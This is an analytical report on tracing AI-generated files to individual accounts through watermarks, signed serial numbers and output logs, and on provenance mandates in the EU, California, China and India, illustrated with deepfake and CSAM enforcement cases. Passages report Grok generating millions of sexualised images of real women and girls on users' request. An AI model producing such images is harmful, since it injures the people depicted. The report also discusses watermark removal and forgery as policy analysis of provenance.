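The chance of a false match also depends on the number of accounts searched. If investigators have narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts by other means, the chance falls to about 4.5 in a billion per file.

Real decoders also output some bits as 1 more often than 0 on unmarked images. Jiang and colleagues calculate that if bits can favor one value by as much as 55 to 45, the false-match rate with 100 million accounts could be as high as 6%, or 60,000 per million files. This upper bound is loose because it treats every account's code as if it matched the decoder's bias, which is impossible when the codes differ. If the provider assigns codes at random, the expected total stays at about 450 whatever the bias.

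The lean does affect which accounts get named, though. An account whose code happened to follow the lean in every bit would be about 137 times as likely as the average account to match an unmarked file. The same innocent customer could therefore be named repeatedly, and an investigator might take the second match as strong confirmation of the first when the lean had caused both.

### Serial numbers in signed metadata

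A provider could instead write a random serial number into each file's signed metadata and keep a private table of which account received which number. The provider could then look up the account without a statistical test, and the signature would show that the provider issued the number. A stranger who reads the number learns nothing about the customer.

The signature covers the image as well as the record. Jiang and colleagues point out that altering a single pixel therefore invalidates it, so moving a record to a different picture is detectable. This also makes the method fragile, because a recompressed copy no longer matches its signature even if the record is still attached. Serial numbers would work best on original files, such as those on a seized phone, and worst on images copied from social media. The provider also has to keep the table for as long as anyone might need it.

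### Matching a file against stored outputs

The third route needs no mark. The provider keeps what its customers generate and, when a suspicious file turns up, searches those records for the same content. Investigators in the ChatGPT warrant case relied on a search like this.

For images, the provider could store and compare fingerprints instead of whole pictures. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a picture's appearance, and it changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Google has watermarked more than 180 billion images and videos, and storing a 32-byte fingerprint for each would take less than six terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

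A search this large makes coincidental matches more likely, because the provider compares the file with every output instead of every account. If fingerprints were 64 random bits and a match required at least 58 to agree, an unrelated file would have a 56% chance of matching at least one of 180 billion outputs. Longer fingerprints solve that, but they can't separate pictures that really look alike. Two customers who ask for the same celebrity in the same pose may get nearly identical images. A user-level watermark would distinguish them, because the two images would carry different codes.

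Log matching still works after someone has stripped the watermark, as long as the picture looks much the same. It fails if the provider has deleted the output, or if the customer made the harmful changes afterwards with other software. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the people who run them keep their own logs or none. It also raises a privacy problem that the other two routes mostly avoid, because the provider must keep some record of everything its customers make to trace a few of them.

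### Why text is harder

Images have far more room for a hidden watermark than text does, because an image has many thousands of pixels and small changes to them are invisible. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI content, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain that changing a few words can significantly alter a passage's meaning. A text watermark can therefore influence the choice of words only where several would fit.

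A passage may have few places where one word can be swapped for a similar one. In an example paragraph in Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), eight of 55 words could be swapped. If each of those words carried one full bit, the paragraph could distinguish 256 accounts. At that rate, distinguishing 100 million accounts takes at least 27 bits, or about 185 words, and a 64-bit code would take about 440 words. Real passages would need to be longer because the alternatives are rarely equally likely, so each choice usually carries less than one bit.

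Every's illustration also shows that a short passage provides weak evidence. Seven of the eight words in the watermarked version match the secret key, compared with four in ordinary writing. Ordinary writing would match in seven or more places by chance about 3.5% of the time. That error rate might be tolerable for a rough guess about whether AI wrote the paragraph, but if each of 100 million accounts had its own key, about 3.5 million of them would match the paragraph that well by chance.

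Jiang and colleagues embedded account codes in text with a system that hides 64 bits in passages of about 250 words. They lowered the threshold for a match to 85%, or 55 bits. By the same arithmetic as before, about 16% of unmarked passages would then match at least one account on a service with 100 million accounts. Paraphrasing reduced correct attribution to almost zero, but retraining the decoder on paraphrased text made it more robust.

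Log matching, by contrast, can work on short passages. A few dozen words quoted exactly are often unique, so a provider that has kept its outputs can find them with an ordinary search. For text, stored records therefore look much more practical than a watermark for tracing an output to an account.

### Forged marks and wrongful accusations

Besides accidental false matches, someone could plant a mark deliberately. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, which makes the original message unreadable, from forgery, which makes the detector read a message the attacker chose. With user-level watermarks, a successful forgery could frame a particular customer.

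Jiang and colleagues think forging a watermark is easy for someone with full access to the watermarking system, but that few attackers would have such access. It seems hard for everyone else. They tested one known forgery method on 1,000 unmarked photographs against three watermarks that adapt their pattern to each image, and it never succeeded. The same method has worked against several watermarks that do not adapt. No successes in 1,000 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and someone may develop a better method. To frame a chosen person, the forger would also need to reproduce that person's code, which the provider keeps secret.

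An innocent person can also end up accused in simpler ways. A thief who uses a stolen account produces files that carry the account's genuine mark. Someone might also turn a harmless AI image into something harmful that still carries the original customer's mark. Google's detector includes a warning that a file may have changed since Google's AI made or edited it.

The mark also does not show how much the AI contributed. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, reports that Claude's marks can appear on human writing that someone used Claude to edit. A student who asked for help with grammar could have the mark treated as proof of cheating. Attaching a name to the mark would make such mistakes more harmful, and many of the people wrongly accused would not have meant to deceive anyone.

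Jiang and colleagues propose that only the provider or a designated authority should be able to look up accounts. That would stop an angry crowd from identifying a customer, but it would also leave the accused dependent on the provider's word. A second safeguard is to require more evidence. The FAQ for Google's detector recommends collecting more than one data point before making a decision, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

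The provider's own log may be the best second piece of evidence. If the code points to an account, the provider can check whether that account generated a similar image. If the log is complete and contains no such image, the match is probably an accident or a forgery. If the image is there but lacks the harmful part, someone altered it later. This check wouldn't reveal that an account was stolen. Investigators would need login records or the device itself for that. Any report of the match should also state how many bits agreed and how many accounts the provider searched, because a 58-bit match is much weaker evidence among 100 million accounts than among 1,000.

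### What services use now

The watermarks now in wide use identify the service that made a file. Constantin reports that Google has put SynthID into more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. In May 2026 the totals were above 100 billion and 60,000 years, so Google has been adding about 570 million images and videos a day. People make about a million checks a day, or roughly one for every 570 newly marked files. Most marked files are harmless and need no check, but it seems that people usually don't check for a mark unless something draws their attention to the file.

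Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in early October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. It reads marks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join them soon. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The terms ban bulk checking by software, and Google limits daily use. These restrictions make it harder to use the detector to test ways around the watermark.

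Rijo notes that the detector's documentation gives no accuracy rates. In a 2025 paper, Google's researchers tested a partner version of the image watermark and detected 99.72% of marked images after the worst of the alterations they tried, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. A service-level check like this could also protect people from false attribution if the provider ran it before looking for an account. If the errors of the two checks were independent, an unmarked file would have about a one in two million chance of passing both.

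Text watermarks are newer, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding them in response to EU law. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's watermark covers its coding tool Codex as well as ChatGPT, and that editing can weaken it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Anthropic is watermarking text from new Claude models everywhere because, according to Every, it can't reliably limit the change to Europe.

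No major service says it embeds account codes. OpenAI's image marks contain no details about the user, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* states that the watermark "can’t be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat". Google describes SynthID as a way to tell whether something was made or edited with its AI or a partner's, and does not mention accounts. A company could embed codes without announcing it, which might help investigators but would not deter anyone.

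Anthropic's assurance protects the privacy of ordinary customers, but anyone planning to misuse Claude can also learn from it that the watermark will not lead to them.

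## What provenance laws require and whom they expose

The four main provenance mandates, in the European Union, California, China and India, do not require AI companies to include account codes in their marks, though a law could. Major AI companies have not announced any such codes. The EU requires only a mark showing that AI made or altered the content, while California, China and India also require the mark to identify the service. Where these jurisdictions expose the person behind a fake, they use other rules, such as identity checks on users or a procedure for telling victims who made it.

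### The European Union

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four separate obligations. The provenance mandate is Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output, in a machine-readable format, as artificially generated or manipulated. The mark does not have to name the company, so a signal meaning only "AI made this" could satisfy the article, though OpenAI's image marks already go beyond that minimum.

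Article 50 also applies to some of the people who use these systems. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists deepfakes and certain published AI text among the cases that need a clear label. The duty falls on "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate therefore has no duty under this law to disclose it, though an advertising agency would.

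On July 24, 2026, shortly before the start date, the EU published an amending regulation that changed the timetable (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). New systems still had to comply from August 2, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2. Both dates have now passed. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

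A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out practical steps for complying. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026), so companies that ignore it may find it harder to show they have met the legal requirement.

### California

California has amended its AI Transparency Act twice. The original, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), covered systems with more than a million monthly users and was due to take effect in January 2026. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start to August 2, 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the bill removed the user threshold, so the Act now covers anyone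 who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

The text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text. The mark must convey:

- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and the provider must offer a free public tool that reads it.

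A provider could keep a private table that matches each unique identifier to an account. But the Act does not require such a table, and a provider could apparently comply with identifiers that it never links to anyone.

Other provisions make tracing harder. The public tool may not display personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. The provider also may not use personal information from files that people check, except as the Act strictly requires. If a victim submits a fake to the tool, the provider therefore seems unable to use that submission to look up who made the fake, and an investigator would need to make a separate request.

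SB 1000 also bars providers from making access to their AI systems depend on personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Read literally, this would stop companies from requiring a name or phone number, because marking a file doesn't require either. It would then be harder to find out who made a piece of content, even though the law is meant to reveal where content comes from. Courts might read the clause more narrowly, because companies also need customer details for billing and security.

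From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect marks that follow widely adopted standards and show users the information in those marks. Websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply models that don't mark their outputs. From 2028, camera makers must build similar marking into new devices, so that authentic photographs can carry a record too.

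The Act's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that broke one requirement for a full year would owe about $1.8 million, which is little to OpenAI but could put a small app out of business. The Act doesn't penalize anyone for making a harmful image, because its duties apply to companies.

### China

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. The English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in the file. The implicit label must be in the file's metadata and include the content's attributes, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so the required implicit label is as easy to lose as any other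 metadata.

China's mandatory national standard sets the format for labels on AI-generated content. Its definition of a provider, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, includes companies that offer AI through programmable interfaces. Building an app on another company's model is therefore not an obvious way to avoid the rules.

Platforms have to check what users post. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform must label the post as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform finds signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. In each case, the platform also adds its name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

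These additions could help investigators find the account that posted a file as well as the service that generated it. A platform's reference number would not show whether the person who posted a fake also made it, but it could lead investigators to someone who knows where the file came from.

Users must also declare AI content when they post it. They may ask an AI service for a file without the visible label, but the service can agree only after setting out the user's responsibilities. It must also keep the relevant logs for at least six months, so a person who requests a fake without that label leaves a record.

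The measures contain no fines of their own. They leave penalties to regulators acting under other laws.

### India

India's amended IT rules took effect on February 20, 2026, ten days after the government issued them. They apply to "intermediaries", a legal category that includes social media platforms. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, commented on an earlier draft and describes the final rules in detail in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

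The rules cover audio and visual content. Lawful AI content must have a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier. According to the law firm JSA (2026), the identifier refers to the computer resource used to create or modify the content. It therefore identifies the service. Large social media companies must also ask users whether their posts are AI-generated and use technical measures to check the answers.

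WITNESS thinks that in practice these duties will fall on the platforms hosting content rather than on AI model developers. The wording could include developers, because it covers any intermediary offering a resource that may enable someone to create synthetic content. If WITNESS is right, many files will reach Indian platforms without a mark from the service that made them, and the platforms will have to rely on detectors that are often wrong.

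India goes furthest in threatening users, and its mandate is the only one of the four that makes services tell them they could be identified. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026) reports that services must also warn people about criminal penalties for unlawful AI content. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) reports that other consequences include account suspension and disclosure of the user's identity to a victim. Because deterrence depends on what people believe, the warning might deter more misuse than the metadata.

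WITNESS objects that a platform could disclose someone's identity without notifying them, giving them a chance to contest it, or applying a clear standard to the complaint. A person posing as a victim might use the procedure to unmask a journalist. WITNESS wants a court to authorise every disclosure. That would protect people from false attribution, but it would delay disclosure to real victims and probably make the threat of being identified less credible to a schoolboy using a nudification app.

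An intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what users post. The ministry circulated draft amendments in March, and in August an official told the Hindustan Times (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026) that the ministry might issue a separate rule obliging intermediaries to follow its guidelines and advisories. Such a rule could let the ministry specify what the identifier must contain without amending the main rules again.

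### Comparison of the four mandates

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must mark** | Providers of generative AI | Producers of generative AI available to the public in the state | Generative AI services | Online intermediaries |
| **Content covered** | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
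| **What the mark must contain** | That AI made or altered the content | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, created or altered | Content attributes, provider's name or code, reference number | Unique identifier for the service's computer resource |
| **Who must preserve or show it** | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | Large platforms, from January 1, 2027 | Platforms | Intermediaries |
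| **Duties on private individuals** | None | None | Declare AI content; do not maliciously remove labels | Declare AI content on large platforms |
| **Penalty** | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation per day | Set by other laws | Loss of safe harbour |
| **Applies from** | August 2, 2026; December 2 for older systems | August 2, 2026; amended September 30 | September 1, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |
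| **Source the mark must identify** | AI | Service | Service | Service |

### From the service to a name

China is the most likely of the four to connect a marked file to a person, because it has separate rules that cover identity verification. The compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions notes that these are its provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for technologies that include deepfakes. Services must check a user's real identity, for instance through a phone number or identity document, before the user can publish. An investigator with an intact file could read the provider's code and the reference number, then ask the provider which account received that number and for the verified identity behind it.

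Tracing a file to a person could fail at several points. The file's metadata may be gone. The measures do not expressly require providers to record which account received each reference number, and they set a minimum period for keeping logs only when a user asks for a file without a visible label. A verified account can also be borrowed or stolen. Identity checks help investigators link an account to a person, but only once they have found the account.

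India's identifier might also be traceable to user accounts. WITNESS warns that the government could compel companies to match identifiers to users, because the rules contain no safeguard against it. Privacy advocates would consider this traceability a serious defect, but the mark wouldn't deter anyone without it. WITNESS would prefer marks that record how a file was made and edited but omit personal information by default, which would protect both journalists and people who make fakes anonymously.

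California's approach is closer to what WITNESS wants, and it may spread. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), experts who led the European code's work on marking describe the two sets of rules as aligned. A company selling in both markets has good reason to build one mark for both, and neither set of rules requires that mark to identify a customer.

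### Bans on removing marks

China has the broadest ban on tampering with labels. No organisation or individual may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or supply tools or services that help others do so. India's rules forbid intermediaries to enable the removal or suppression of labels and metadata. From 2027, California will forbid large platforms to knowingly strip standard-compliant provenance records, as far as that is technically feasible. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act does not ban removal.

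A ban on users removing marks is hard to enforce because someone who removes a mark also removes the evidence that could have identified them. The ban could add to the punishment of a person whom the police find by other means, but it does little to increase the chance of finding them.

Rules for companies look more practical than rules for individuals. A business that sells mark removal has to advertise, so regulators can find it. Platforms can change how they process uploads, and a single change might preserve the records on millions of files. California's rule could therefore do more for attribution than China's ban on mark removal by individuals, even though it doesn't penalize misusers.

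### Enforcement so far

The European and Californian mandates are too new to have much of a record. National authorities in the EU have had the power to enforce Article 50 since August 2, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), but the deadline for older systems passed only at the start of December.

Two weeks after California's law took effect, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that required detection tools were missing. SB 1000 then narrowed what officials could pursue. It ends any earlier lawsuit over conduct that the amended Act permits, such as failing to offer users a visible label.

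If California fines a provider until it marks its images, more fakes will be traceable to that provider, but not to the people who made them. WITNESS points to a different approach, an EU action against X and Grok over the mass generation of sexual deepfakes. The action targets the service's role in creating the images, so it could protect victims without anyone tracing a user.

### The dispute over purpose

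None of the four mandates states deterrence as its aim, although India's government comes close. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior technology minister, presented labels and traceable metadata to parliament as a way to help users recognise synthetic material and to prevent deception or misuse. He also argued that the rules strengthen user accountability, partly by making people aware of the legal consequences.

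Chinese officials mostly talk about false information. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, calls using AI to fabricate and spread false information a common global challenge. The labeling measures also tell AI services to share label information to help combat related crime. This requirement implies an interest in catching offenders, which is different from expecting fear of being traced to deter them.

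In SB 1000, California's legislature calls provenance "paramount" to preventing fraud, extortion and other malicious uses. It expects provenance to help by letting consumers check what they see. For example, a finance clerk who can tell that a video of the boss is synthetic may refuse to send the money. The EU's stated purpose is broader and less concerned with crime. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) quotes the code's objectives, which include improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI.

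Supporters in California make much the same argument as the legislature. In Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, the organisation's Grace Gedye connected the 2025 amendment to scammers' use of deepfakes. Consumer Reports expects the law to help people tell authentic content from AI content. The case for holding makers accountable is much more prominent in India.

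Critics such as the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argue that marking will not affect people who abuse AI, since they can remove the marks or use tools that never add them. California's legislative staff partly agree. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy" and warns that screenshots and ordinary editing software can strip marks relatively easily. It adds that people can put an AI mark on an authentic image to discredit it. Screenshots do not always strip marks, however, since the watermark in the McConnell image survived them.

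According to the same analysis, nudification sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Businesses that undress people in images without their consent have little reason to help identify their customers, which supports the critics. The critics' argument is weaker for impulsive users of mainstream tools, who did not choose a tool for its lack of marks. Many of these users' fakes will now carry a mark, but only India requires services to warn users that they could be identified.

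## How likely a misuser is to be identified and punished

### The identification chain

For a mark in a file to end in punishment for the person who made it, six things have to happen:

1. **Tool:** the misuser worked with a covered tool, meaning an AI service that marks its outputs.
2. **Survival:** the mark is still readable in the copy that turns up.
3. **Report and check:** someone reports the content, and someone checks it for a mark.
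4. **Disclosure:** the provider finds the account that made the content and hands over its details.
5. **Person:** those details lead to the human being who was using the account.
6. **Action:** a court, school, employer or other authority punishes that person.

Together these links form the identification chain. Each probability assumes that the earlier links held, so the chance of punishment is their product. With values chosen purely for illustration, it comes to

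$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.005$$

or 0.5%, about one harmful output in 200. Leaving out the last link gives the certainty of apprehension, 1.7%, which on Nagin's reading of the research is the number more likely to deter.

All six inputs are assumptions. The table shows how much the result would improve if one link never failed and the others stayed the same.

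| Link | Assumed probability | Chance of punishment if this link never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| Survival | 0.8 | 0.6% |
| Report and check | 0.1 | 5.0% |
| Disclosure | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| Person | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Action | 0.3 | 1.7% |

A watermark that nobody could remove would raise the chance of punishment only from 0.5% to about 0.6%, because most marks already survive. Increasing the share of harmful outputs that people report and check, from 10% to 12.5%, would have the same effect. Tripling that share to 30% would raise the chance of punishment to about 1.5%.

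The 0.5% chance of punishment applies to one output, and people who make fakes often make many. Suppose that all of one person's fakes come from the same tool and account, so that they differ only in whether the mark survives and whether anyone reports and checks them. The chance of punishment then rises to 3.6% after ten fakes and levels off at 6.3% after a hundred, because making more fakes doesn't raise the chance if the tool leaves no mark or the provider never answers the police.

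The chain also counts only punishments that start from a mark, but a victim may recognise the culprit, or the provider may notice the abuse on its own service. If those routes already catch 5% of misusers, and marks would independently catch 0.5%, adding marks raises the total to just under 5.5%. Estimates of a marking law's effect should count only that increase.

### Evidence on tools, survival and checking

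There is no reliable count of harmful fakes by the tool that made them, so 0.6 is a guess. The images in one lawsuit allegedly came from different kinds of tool. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexual images made from their photographs, and two more plaintiffs joined them in July 2026. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that police told one of the new plaintiffs that her stepfather used Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. For the Tennessee claims, the complaint alleges that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on image tools from Stability AI, whose models are open-weight. The maker of an open-weight model generally cannot see what users ask for, so it would have no account to disclose.

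The evidence on whether marks survive is better, though most of it comes from laboratory tests like Google's, in which the mark stayed readable in nearly all images. No comparable figure exists for harmful images in ordinary circulation. The assumed survival rate of 0.8 allows for rougher handling than the laboratory tests included. Even if it is too low, the table shows that a higher value would change the result little.

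Nobody has measured what share of harmful AI outputs people both report and check. The daily number of checks with Google's detector doesn't measure this share, because most marked files are harmless and nobody has a reason to check them.

Staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, classed more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI*. Online services flagged just over 11,000 as AI-generated in the same period, about 7% as many, even though NCMEC added an option for this to its form in October 2023. All of these files had already been reported, so the gap suggests that even companies with a legal duty to report abuse material often don't establish, or don't pass on, that AI made it.

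### Evidence on disclosure

The number of government requests OpenAI receives is rising fast, but it doesn't measure how often police who start with a harmful file obtain the right account. The 0.7 probability used here is again an assumption. It is probably too high, because it includes the chance that the provider can find the account, and today's service-level marks identify only the service that produced the file.

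Reports that companies send on their own initiative give some indication of what information companies hand over. TechNadu's *8 Tech Giants’ CSAM Reporting Deficiencies Investigated Following NCMEC Documented Findings* lists companies that NCMEC criticised for incomplete reports in 2025, with the share of each company's reports that contained usable location information. The share was 0% of 2,838 reports for Invoke AI, an image-generation company, and 45% of 768 for Zoom. It was also 0% of 1.1 million reports for Amazon's AI division, but NCMEC explains that those reports concerned suspected abuse material in AI training datasets, so they provide little evidence about whether Amazon would identify a misuser. NCMEC singled these companies out for poor reporting, so their figures can't be generalised to the industry.

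In the Wyoming case, missing data seems to have slowed the police. The complaint alleges that the plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. xAI sent NCMEC a single report, in February 2026. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes an account of the suit saying that the report contained only the original photograph. The complaint says that xAI also withheld the suspect's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, despite several requests from officials. Police eventually found him by some other means, searched his devices and charged him, and he died by suicide two days later. These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment. If they are true, the police were delayed because xAI withheld information that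 would have identified him quickly.

Political pressure appears to have improved companies' reports. In April 2026 Grassley (2026), a US senator, wrote to Elon Musk that he was concerned some companies were not giving NCMEC and the police enough data to prosecute suspects. The inquiry also covered seven other companies. xAI replied that its reports now include IP addresses and session data, which it keeps for 12 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* quotes a letter in which NCMEC credits all the companies with significant improvements and more actionable reports. Neither statement includes a new percentage, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But the change required no new watermark or law, and it might have mattered more than either in the Wyoming case.

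### Evidence on finding the person

Police can still trace an account with a false name to its user if the provider records where the connection came from. An IP address may not be enough, because internet companies often give many customers the same one. The port number, a second number attached to each connection, lets the internet company identify the customer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* lists port numbers among the details that companies agreed to add to their reports to help police locate users.

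There is no published figure for the share of disclosed AI accounts that police connect to a person. The assumed share of 0.5 is probably too low for someone who used their everyday account at home and too high for a fraud crew with stolen documents.

### Evidence on punishment

xAI's court filings contain the nearest thing to a measured outcome. In its July 2026 complaint against a Grok user, quoted by Techdirt, the company states that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, "resulting in (at least) 244 arrests". That is one arrest for every 302 reports, or 0.33%, and one for every 214 suspended accounts.

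Those rates are far below those in the illustrative chain, where a file that has been reported and checked has a 10.5% chance of leading to punishment (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Replacing those three links with xAI's rate of arrests per report would lower the overall result from 0.5% to 0.016%, or about one output in 6,300.

The true rate is probably higher than 0.33%. Several reports may concern one person, police were probably still working through recent ones, and xAI may not hear about every arrest. Many of the users may also live in countries whose police do not tell NCMEC what happened. But the rate may be lower for other kinds of misuse. These reports concern child sexual abuse, for which the United States has a national reporting centre and dedicated police units, while a woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her has no such support. An arrest also does not mean that a court will punish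 the person.

There is no such count for adult victims in the UK. The charity Refuge says that police and prosecutors don't effectively enforce the law on sharing intimate images, real or synthetic, and calls the conviction rates "woefully low". Schools and employers can act on less proof than a criminal court needs, so 0.3 may be too low for a teenager who targets a classmate, if someone tells the school.

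### The Grok investigations in the UK

Grok's public replies on X offer a natural test of the steps that come after finding a misuser's account, because finding the account often took no technical work. Users made their requests to Grok in posts from their own X accounts, so anyone who saw the exchange could see which account had asked.

A wave of sexualised images began in late December 2025, soon after Grok gained an image-editing feature. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes millions of these images, mainly of women and girls, and says that Musk and his companies took weeks to bring the wave under control.

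One target was Daisy Dixon, an academic in Cardiff. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, X users took photographs she had posted of herself in gym clothes and a bikini and asked Grok to alter them. Grok first changed her hair or makeup, and later put her in a thong and made her pose more sexually. It refused a request to depict her in a "rape factory". Davies (2026), in *Grok deepfakes*, remembers three days at the end of 2025 when her X feed filled with posts from angry women who had found such images of themselves, and with abuse of those women for objecting.

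On January 6, 2026, Musk warned in a post that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (Maruf, *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Techdirt points out that Musk had earlier joined in by asking Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and had replied "perfect" to the result. A user could reasonably have wondered how serious the threat was.

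Few cases seem to have reached police records in those first weeks. Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched its sexual offences from December 1 to January 13 for the keyword "AI" and found none relating to Grok or X. Avon and Somerset Police's *Offences mentioning GROK august 2025- 13 January 2026* (2026) reports that a search of crime summaries for "Grok" produced one result, a typing error for "from". The Avon and Somerset force warns that keyword searches miss any case in which the officer didn't write the word down. Victims may also have gone to the police later. Still, neither force found a relevant case at the height of a wave that produced millions of images, which is consistent with a low probability of reporting.

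The UK offence of creating an intimate deepfake without consent, or requesting one, took effect on February 6, after the worst of the wave (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Criminal offences don't normally apply to earlier conduct. Sharing such images was already illegal, but when Grok posts an image that a user only requested, the user could dispute who shared it. That argument doesn't help anyone who has requested one since February 6, because the request itself is now an offence.

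IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (September 29, 2026) reports that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases, including Jess Davies's. Some users were anonymous, some suspects were overseas, and victims said X did not answer requests for information.

In these cases, the early links in the chain held without extra effort, but the disclosure, person and action links failed. A user-level watermark would have added nothing where the requesting account was already visible. It could have helped with images from Grok's separate app or website, where outsiders can't see the request, but a watermark can't return a suspect from another country.

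Regulators have concentrated on the companies. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X and sent it legally binding requests for information, but concluded that the law did not let it investigate image creation by the standalone Grok service. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the same kind of images. These actions may make Grok safer, but they pose little risk to individual users.

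### Cases that reached a person

Terry Harwood, the user whom xAI sued in July 2026, was identified even though he had allegedly been using fake accounts. According to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026), CyberTipline reports led investigators to Harwood, whom they arrested on February 26 and charged with eight felony counts, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. The announcement notes that all defendants are presumed innocent. IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) adds that xAI's own reporting helped trigger the investigation.

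The arrest came quickly, eight days after the last upload that xAI alleges. The identification began with activity a company could see on its own service, and the attorney general's announcement mentions no watermark. Two of the three other men in that announcement, whose cases were unrelated, were identified the same way. In June the South Carolina Attorney General's *York man arrested on three Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) reported another arrest that began with a CyberTipline report, this time in a case involving AI-made files.

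xAI's later lawsuit against Harwood has a partly financial purpose. Techdirt explains that xAI relies on a clause in its terms of service to argue that Harwood should cover what it may have to pay his victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, understands it to be the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced. If it succeeds, it would add a large civil debt to the possible sanctions, which raises severity for people whom the police have already caught but leaves the chance of getting caught where it was.

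A case in Singapore involved a much milder image. TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for AI crocodile picture* reports that Ye Lin, a 30-year-old from Myanmar, allegedly shared an AI-generated picture of a crocodile at Pandan Reservoir on August 20, 2026. The national water agency stopped rowing and canoeing there while it searched for the animal. After deciding the picture was fake, the agency reported Ye Lin to the police, so it evidently knew who he was by then. A watermark might have helped the agency call off the search sooner, but the watermarks now in wide use could not have identified him.

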